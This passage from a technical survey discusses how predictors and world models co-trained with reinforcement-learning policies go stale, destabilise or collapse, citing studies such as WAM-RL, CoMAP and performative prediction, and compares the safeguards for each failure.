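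Larger predictors were wrong less often, but they were slower and saved no more time than smaller ones. The method saved no time on mathematics problems, where the agent spent only about a fifth of its time waiting for tools.

### What a stale predictor costs

Montgomery and colleagues compared two predictors, one that kept training alongside the 8-billion-parameter policy and one that was frozen after step 100. Times are in seconds per episode.

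| Policy's training step | Exact matches, updated (%) | Exact matches, frozen (%) | Time, no predictor | Time, updated | Time, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59.1 | 59.1 | 23.1 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 200 | 62.6 | 57.9 | 23.2 | 21.4 | 21.7 |
| 300 | 59.9 | 54.2 | 28.0 | 25.0 | 25.2 |
| 400 | 64.0 | 56.0 | 32.5 | 28.9 | 29.6 |
| 500 | 66.4 | 57.4 | 42.0 | 38.1 | 39.7 |

By step 500, the updated predictor was about 9 points ahead of the frozen one and saved 3.9 seconds per episode, compared with 2.2. At earlier steps, the differences in time saved were small enough to be due to chance.

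Covariate shift may explain only part of this gap. The frozen predictor lost less than 2 points between steps 100 and 500, while the updated one gained about 7. The updated predictor had also trained on five times as many batches by step 500. Training the frozen predictor on just as many extra rollouts from the step-100 policy would separate the effect of recent data from the effect of additional data.

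A stale predictor wastes time and computing power, but it shouldn't change what the policy learns. Wrong predictions, and any commands the policy based on them, never enter the training data. The check also can't bias which commands are kept, because it compares only the predicted and real tool outputs. When these match, the policy has written its next command from the same text it would have seen by waiting for the real output.

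This conclusion rests on the algorithm's design, because Montgomery and colleagues didn't train a policy with the predictor running. They saved the rollouts from each policy's training, then trained the predictors on them in the original order. In tests of the finished 32-billion-parameter policy, the average reward was 84.6% without predictions and 83.9% with them, a difference that chance could easily produce. In systems that update the policy as soon as some rollouts finish, faster collection might still affect which rollouts go into each update.

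SPA has no such protection, because the policy learns from the predicted states themselves. Leaving the model's own mistaken states in the training data lowered final success from 59.8% to 39.2%, which is worse than skipping the prediction training.

### Improving the agent and its world model together

In *CoMAP*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep the predictor separate but let it influence each decision. The agent drafts an action, a text world model predicts the result, and the agent then keeps or revises the draft. If the world model is out of date, it can lead the agent to a worse action, which also changes the data that both models learn from next.

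Both models first learn from expert demonstrations and recorded transitions, then train together for three rounds. The world model learns from the real results of the agent's actions, and the agent learns when to revise a draft and what to do instead.

The world model also learns from a slowly changing copy of itself, called the teacher, which sees the real result and supplies a probability for each possible next word. If the world model and the teacher disagree too much about what an action changes, the agent trains with the real result instead of the predicted one. This protects the agent from poor predictions early in training. (The next section explains why updating two models together can otherwise become unstable.)

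Liu and colleagues tested the method on household tasks, science experiments, online shopping and tool use. With 4-billion-parameter models, its average success rate was 60.2%, compared with 51.5% for the best earlier method they trained on the same base model. With 8-billion-parameter models, the rates were 72.1% and 69.5%. Over two-fifths of the smaller models' gain came from one of the six test sets, a set of unfamiliar household tasks where success rose from 48.5% to 70.7%.

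The world model also got better at predicting the changes an action causes. On Liu and colleagues' scale from 0 to 100, the 4-billion-parameter version scored 45 after ordinary supervised training, 76 after training on the agent's own transitions, and 85 with the full method. Most of the improvement therefore came with data from the current agent.

Freezing the world model after its initial training reduced its score on ALFWorld by 27% for the smaller model and 29% for the larger one. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the agent succeeded with the frozen world model, so it's unclear how much of the agent's gain depends on continuing to train the world model. The predictions do matter, because removing them from the agent's input lowered its success rate by 9.8% and 24.1%.

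Their figures on harmful revisions are less reliable. They report that on WebShop the agent revised 7% of the drafts that would have succeeded and spoiled 9% of them, which can't both be true.

To teach the agent when to revise, the software must return to an earlier state and compare what follows from the draft with what follows from an expert's action. A simulator allows this, but a live website usually doesn't, because the software can't undo a purchase or a sent message.

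## Updating predictor and policy at the same time: why training becomes unstable

Liu and colleagues trained their language agent and its text world model together, and both kept improving. But joint training can also become unstable, because each network learns from the other while both are still changing. The risk is greatest in world-action models, which are robot systems whose policy takes the predictor's internal features as input instead of its finished output.

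### A policy that reads the predictor's features

*WAM-RL* (Qian, Chi and colleagues, 2026) trained such a system in simulation. A video predictor generates the next camera frames from the frames so far. As it does this, it computes features, which are long lists of numbers describing the scene, and the policy turns these features into movements.

Both networks started from a model trained on expert demonstrations and then learned from the robot's own attempts. The predictor trained on video of the successful attempts, and the policy was rewarded for making the real video match the predicted one. For example, if the predicted video showed the gripper lifting a can, the reward was higher the more closely the camera's video matched it.

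Suppose the policy has learned to close the gripper when the seventh feature is above 0.5, because in the original predictor this meant the object was between the fingers. Fine-tuning might move that information to the twelfth feature or reverse its sign. The predictor's later layers change too, so the generated video can be as good as before. But the policy still uses the seventh feature in the old way, so it closes the gripper at the wrong moments.

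This problem doesn't show up in the predictor's error, because the predictions are accurate. The right action for a given list of features has changed, so the problem isn't covariate shift either.

Qian and colleagues therefore keep a frozen copy of the original predictor and penalise the new one for drifting away from it. If $z_t$ is the new predictor's list of features at step $t$, and $z_t^{\text{old}}$ is the frozen copy's list for the same frames, the new predictor minimises

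$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{video}}+\lambda\,\mathbb E_t\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal N(z_t,\Sigma)\,\Vert\,\mathcal N(z_t^{\text{old}},\Sigma_{\text{old}})\big)\right].$$

Here $\mathcal L_{\text{video}}$ is the error in predicting the video and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. A Kullback–Leibler divergence compares probability distributions, and the features are plain numbers. Qian and colleagues therefore put a bell curve around each feature, with a width that reflects how much the feature usually varies. If the old and new widths are equal, the divergence is simply

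$$\frac12\sum_i\frac{(z_i-z_i^{\text{old}})^2}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

A shift of 0.2 in a feature adds 2 to the penalty if the feature usually varies by 0.1, but only 0.005 if it usually varies by 2.

Dreamer 4 uses a similar penalty to keep its policy close to an imitator. WAM-RL applies the penalty to the predictor instead. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that this also limits how much the predictor can learn beyond its original training.

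*AIM* (2026) describes a stricter safeguard for a similar robot system. Reinforcement learning updates only the part that outputs actions, and the video generator stays frozen to avoid what the paper calls "catastrophic drift" in its predictions. The policy's reward comes partly from success at the task and partly from a frozen map of promising places to act, so this training never corrects errors in the map.

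### How strong the evidence is

Qian and colleagues write that fine-tuning both networks without the penalty causes "severe instability", but they report no such run. Although the explanation is plausible, readers can't tell how severe the instability was or whether a smaller learning rate would have prevented it.

They do report success rates for the complete method. "Policy only" is an existing reinforcement learning method, $\pi_{\text{RL}}$, that leaves the predictor alone.

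| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Policy only | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | 68% | 78% | 82% |
| RLBench, watering plants | 19% | 18% | 22% |

Qian and colleagues conclude that joint training is critical for long tasks such as watering plants. The table supports this only weakly, because joint training beat policy-only training by the same four points on both benchmarks. They also give no trial counts or error bars. With 100 trials per method, the standard error of the difference on the watering task would be almost six points. A four-point difference on that task would need roughly 800 trials per method to reach twice its standard error.

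The comparison also changes two things at once, because the policy-only method doesn't use the video-matching reward. In a separate test of different rewards on the watering task, comparing the videos pixel by pixel gave 21%. The paper doesn't specify whether the predictor was learning in that test, but if it was frozen, updating it added only one percentage point.

### A measured collapse

The evidence is better for a related failure, in which the predictor is trained with an action encoder instead of a policy. In *Co-Evolving Latent Action World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wanted to train a controllable world model on videos with no record of actions. Their encoder takes two consecutive frames and outputs codes for what changed between them. The predictor then generates the later frame from the earlier frame and the codes. Ideally, the codes come to stand for actions such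 as "move the arm left". Each action combines two codes from a codebook of 32, which allows 1,024 different actions.

Training a fresh encoder together with OpenSora, a pretrained video generator, quickly made the codes useless. The share of codes in use rose briefly, then dropped to zero, and the most common code soon accounted for nearly 100% of choices. A code that never varies carries no information about the action, so it can't control the video.

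Wang and colleagues suspect that the generator learned to ignore the encoder. A pretrained generator can already predict the next frame fairly well, while an untrained encoder's codes are random. Ignoring these codes lowers the prediction error at first, but then the encoder gets no useful signal about which codes would have improved the prediction.

Two further runs fit this explanation. An encoder that had already learned good codes with another predictor also deteriorated quickly, then improved too slowly to be practical. But training didn't collapse when both the encoder and the generator started from random weights. The problem therefore seems to be a mismatch between the encoder and the generator's existing weights, rather than joint training alone.

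Their remedy is a warm-up of 8,000 steps, during which the generator's pretrained weights stay frozen and only the encoder and the layers connecting it to the generator learn. After that, everything trains together. Longer warm-ups generally made joint training more stable.

Joint training is harder, but Wang and colleagues found that it worked better than the usual two-stage approach, which trains the encoder first and then freezes it. In five simulated robot tasks, a planner succeeded 21.2% of the time with the jointly trained world model and 7.7% with the two-stage one, even though joint training took fewer steps (38,000 versus 60,000). Freezing the encoder after the warm-up made the video quality level off early, and keeping the generator frozen slowed the encoder's progress.

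This training used no reward and a fixed set of videos, so no policy could shift the data. Fresh data from a current policy, which helped in many earlier cases, wouldn't have prevented the collapse.

*Learning What Actions Change* (2026) avoids a similar shortcut by freezing its encoders. The method makes small random changes to actions and checks that features of the generated video respond to them as they do in real video. An encoder that kept learning could output a constant, so that neither video's features responded to actions. The two responses would then match perfectly, and the world model would learn nothing about actions. The paper gives this as a reason for freezing the encoders but doesn't test it.

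### Predictor and policy as players in a game

A policy adds another difficulty, because it also decides which data the predictor gets. Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat the two as players in a game. If $J(\pi,\hat M)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in the world model $\hat M$, and $\ell(\hat M,\mu^\pi)$ is the model's prediction error on the states and actions that $\pi$ visits in reality, the players solve

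$$\max_\pi J(\pi,\hat M)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{\hat M}\ell(\hat M,\mu^\pi).$$

The predictor and the policy each have an objective that depends on the other. If both update at once, each improves against a version of the other that is being replaced. As a result, the predictor is trained on states the policy is leaving and hasn't learned the ones the policy is moving to.

With complete updates, each policy trains in a model fitted to data from two policies earlier. Policy 1 supplies the data for model 2, where policy 3 trains, while policy 2 supplies the data for model 3. If each model fits only the latest data, policy 3 therefore learns nothing from policy 2's data.

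Rajeswaran and colleagues instead use a Stackelberg game, like the one in the offline methods, with a slow leader and a fast follower. This gives two schemes:

- Policy as leader: collect data with the current policy, fit the model to them as well as possible, then improve the policy by one small step.
- Model as leader: find the best policy for the current model, collect data with it, then change the model only slightly.

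In practice, the second scheme pools all the data collected so far and trains the model on it for a few passes. The old data slow the model's changes. Ross and Bagnell's helicopter method works this way.

Rajeswaran and colleagues compared the two schemes against simultaneous updates on four simulated tasks: turning an object with a three-fingered claw, turning a four-legged robot to face a given direction, reaching with a seven-joint arm, and repositioning a pen with a 24-joint hand. They ran each method with five random seeds.

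| | Small policy steps | Full policy optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| **Small model steps** | Simultaneous: slow, with rapid fluctuations | Model as leader: steady progress |
| **Full model fitting** | Policy as leader: steady and fastest | Simultaneous: no consistent progress |

In the paper's experiments, large changes to either the predictor or the policy were fine as long as the other changed slowly, but large changes to both prevented reliable learning. Updating both at once in small steps eventually reached a success rate of nearly 100%, though it needed much more data, about as much as a leading model-free method on the two tasks where the paper compares them.

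The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of step size from the effect of update order. Both successful schemes updated the predictor and policy in turn, while both unsuccessful ones updated them at the same time. Testing large steps with alternating updates would show how much of the instability comes from step size alone.

### A stable pair can still be a poor one

If neither player can improve much, the pair is near an equilibrium. Rajeswaran and colleagues prove that the policy's return then falls short of the best possible one by at most

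$$\epsilon_\pi+\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}\sqrt{\epsilon_M}}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,D.$$

Here $\epsilon_\pi$ is how much better some other policy would do in the model, and $\epsilon_M$ is the model's error on the current policy's data. $D$ is the total variation distance between what the best policy would visit in reality and what it would visit in the model.

More computation and data can shrink the first two terms but not the third, because the data come from the current policy rather than the best one. With a discount of 0.9 and a maximum reward of 1, the third term is $20D$. Since no policy can earn more than 10, the guarantee rules nothing out once $D$ reaches 0.5. The predictor can therefore be perfectly accurate on the current policy's data, and the policy optimal under that predictor, even when a much better policy exists.

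A predictor that works well with the policy it trained with may also be poor on its own. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) examines agents that reached high scores while policy and world model trained together. When frozen and used alone, their world models often generated wrong continuations of the game and supported only weak play. One possible reason is that constant updates had been correcting the model's errors during training. The researchers tested this by freezing the model partway through, and concluded that the updates can help but don't fully explain the gap.

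### When repeated refitting settles down

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied a wider class of loops, in which using a predictor changes the data it is next trained on. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges more interest, which makes default more likely. They point out that reinforcement learning also fits this description because the policy determines which states and actions appear in the data.

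If $\mathcal D(\theta)$ is the distribution of data that results from using a predictor with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ is the loss, each refit gives

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_t)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right].$$

A stable predictor is one that a refit leaves unchanged. Whether refitting leads to one depends on three numbers:

- The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move when the parameters move by one unit.
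- The smoothness $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change.
- The curvature $m$ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that one refit multiplies the distance between any two predictors by at most $\varepsilon\beta/m$. If $\varepsilon<m/\beta$, this factor is below 1 and repeated refitting converges to a single stable predictor. They also give examples in which refitting does not converge because one of the conditions fails. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states the theorem with the same three conditions.

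The simplest case has a predictor that is a single number. Suppose that using the value $\theta$ makes the average outcome $1+r\theta$, and that each refit sets the predictor to this average:

$$\theta_{t+1}=1+r\,\theta_t.$$

With a squared error, $\beta$ and $m$ are equal and the sensitivity is the absolute value of $r$, so refitting converges if $r$ is between −1 and 1. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) states the same condition as a requirement that the map from one prediction to the next bring any two starting points closer together.

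Each loop in the table starts at 1. The last two columns use modified refitting rules, one that moves only halfway to the new value and one that uses equal parts of the data from the last two rounds.

| Round | $r=0.5$ | $r=-1.2$ | $r=-1.2$, half steps | $r=-1.2$, two rounds of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.50 | −0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.24 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
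| 3 | 1.88 | −0.49 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 1.94 | 1.59 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1.97 | −0.90 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 3.83 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

With $r=0.5$, the predictor settles at 2. With $r=-1.2$, the stable value is about 0.45, but each refit overshoots it by 20% more than the last. Moving only halfway to each new fit removes the overshoot almost at once, and including older data in each refit also shrinks the swings. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves more generally that using data from earlier rounds makes refitting converge for a broader class of problems.

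Slower steps don't help when the loop reinforces itself. With $r=1.2$, the predictor goes from 1 to 2.2 and then 3.64. With half steps, it goes from 1 to 1.6 and then 2.26, so it still diverges, but more slowly.

Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants who change their records in response to a credit score. Refitting converged within a few rounds when the applicants reacted weakly and diverged when they reacted strongly. A version that took one gradient step per round also converged for weak reactions, although none of the settings met the theorem's condition for that version. The conditions are sufficient for convergence but can therefore be stricter than necessary.

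For a reward-seeking policy, the sensitivity can be very high. If the model predicts rewards of 5.00 and 5.01 for two routes, changing one prediction by 0.02 can make the policy take the other route on every attempt. Small policy steps reduce this sensitivity, which helps explain why Rajeswaran and colleagues' policy-as-leader scheme is stable. Large neural networks also generally lack the curvature that the theorem requires, so the theorem can guide the design of a training loop but can't guarantee that the loop will be stable.

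With limited data, the guarantee is even weaker. It ensures only that the predictor gets close to the stable one, and it requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of values in each data point. If each point has ten values, getting twice as close takes about $2^{10}=1{,}024$ times as much data.

Some loops have no stable predictor. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so refitting alternates between 0 and 1 forever. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) addresses strong feedback by choosing at random among several predictors. In the example, an engineer can use predictions just below and just above one half equally often. Half the outcomes are then zeros and half are ones, and no single prediction would fit them noticeably better. The 2012 helicopter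 guarantee also covers a random mixture, but of policies instead of predictors, and relies on the same kind of no-regret algorithm.

### What the loop needs under covariate shift

If the model class contains the true relation and the data cover everything that matters, the best fit under pure covariate shift is the same whichever policy collected the data. A refit then gives the right answer immediately, which corresponds to $r=0$. The loop can oscillate only if the best fit depends on where the data come from, which requires misspecification or limited data.

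Misspecification can produce the unstable map above. For example, suppose a robot chooses a push $x$, where negative values are pushes to the left. The real gain is $x-1.2x^2$, and the push incurs a known energy penalty of $x^2/2$. The predictor wrongly assumes that the gain is proportional to the push, $\theta x$.

1. The policy maximises $\theta x-x^2/2$, so it chooses $x=\theta$.
2. At that push, the real gain per unit is $1-1.2\theta$.
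3. The engineer refits the line to the new data, which gives $\theta_{t+1}=1-1.2\,\theta_t$.

The robot's surroundings never change, but the pushes swing more and more widely because no straight line fits the curve. If the predictor had an added squared term, it would fit the curve exactly after data from two different pushes, and the swings would stop. With data from only one push, many curves would fit equally well, and the predictor could still be wrong about all other pushes.

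The stable value, $x\approx0.45$, is also not the best one. There, the line fits its own data perfectly and the robot's net gain is 0.103, but a push of 0.29 would raise the gain to 0.147. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later review, points out that the theorem on refitting doesn't require any predictor to be correct. The theorem therefore still applies to such a case.

If the model were accurate for every state and action, the policy could safely change at any speed. Rajeswaran and colleagues consider such a model impractical for most tasks because, for example, a walking robot would have to record every way it could fall.

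In WAM-RL, the correct prediction for a given input changes along with the distribution of inputs, so the problem is more than covariate shift. The video predictor receives past frames but no actions, so the correct prediction depends on what the policy will do next. Even a perfectly flexible predictor with unlimited data would have to keep changing as the policy improves.

### Four risks and their safeguards

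| Risk | Safeguard | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor's features change under the policy | Keep them near a frozen copy, freeze the predictor, or warm up a new partner first | The predictor adapts less, or training takes an extra phase |
| Each side chases a moving target | Let one side move slowly, or hold one fixed while the other learns | Predictions or policies can lag behind |
| The predictor forgets earlier data | Keep old data in the training pool | Old data mislead if the environment changes |
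| The predictor sees only successes | Add failed attempts | Failures need labels or must stay out of imitation training |

Moving features are a risk only if one network uses another's internal features. An agent that receives predicted text, or a policy that receives finished video frames, doesn't depend on how the predictor stores information. A warm-up can still help such systems for a different reason. Liu and colleagues found that leaving out their world model's warm-up severely reduced its basic ability to predict.

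Jiang and colleagues rarely refit WoVR's video model, partly to keep training stable. Luo and colleagues' Rollback uses fixed versions within each search, which also limits the risk of instability. So does the leader-follower scheme that Chen, Xu and colleagues prefer to RAMBO's alternating updates. But a predictor that learns too slowly falls behind the policy, as the frozen predictor in Montgomery and colleagues' ObsSpec does.

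Training can become unstable when the predictor forgets earlier data. Suppose route A is worth 5 and route B is worth 4, and the predictor optimistically values any route it has no data on at 10. The policy tries A, and the predictor learns its true value. The policy then tries B, which is still valued at 10. If the predictor trains only on the latest data, it forgets what it learned about A and values it at 10 again, so the policy switches back and forth forever. If the predictor trains on both results, the policy settles on A.

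Old data are harmful when the environment itself changes. Rajeswaran and colleagues changed the length of a simulated arm's forearm partway through training. The policy-as-leader scheme, which fits its model to recent data, recovered faster than the scheme that kept all its data. When they moved the targets the arm had to reach, the scheme that kept all its data adapted faster because its model was accurate over a wider area. Under covariate shift, old data remain correct, so keeping them is usually better.

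Qian and colleagues found that WAM-RL's updated predictor more often showed the robot trying again after a missed grasp. The predictor trains only on successful attempts, which can include such recoveries, so it never sees the attempts where recovery failed. Even if the robot recovers from only 30% of missed grasps, every missed grasp in the training videos is followed by a recovery, and the predictor would learn to expect one every time.

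For WAM-RL this bias is partly useful, because the policy uses the predicted video as a plan, and a plan should show the robot trying again. The same predictor would be unreliable for estimating whether a policy will succeed, as VLAW's tests with expert demonstrations showed. Correcting the bias requires recordings of failed attempts, and the penalty that keeps features near a frozen copy does not help.
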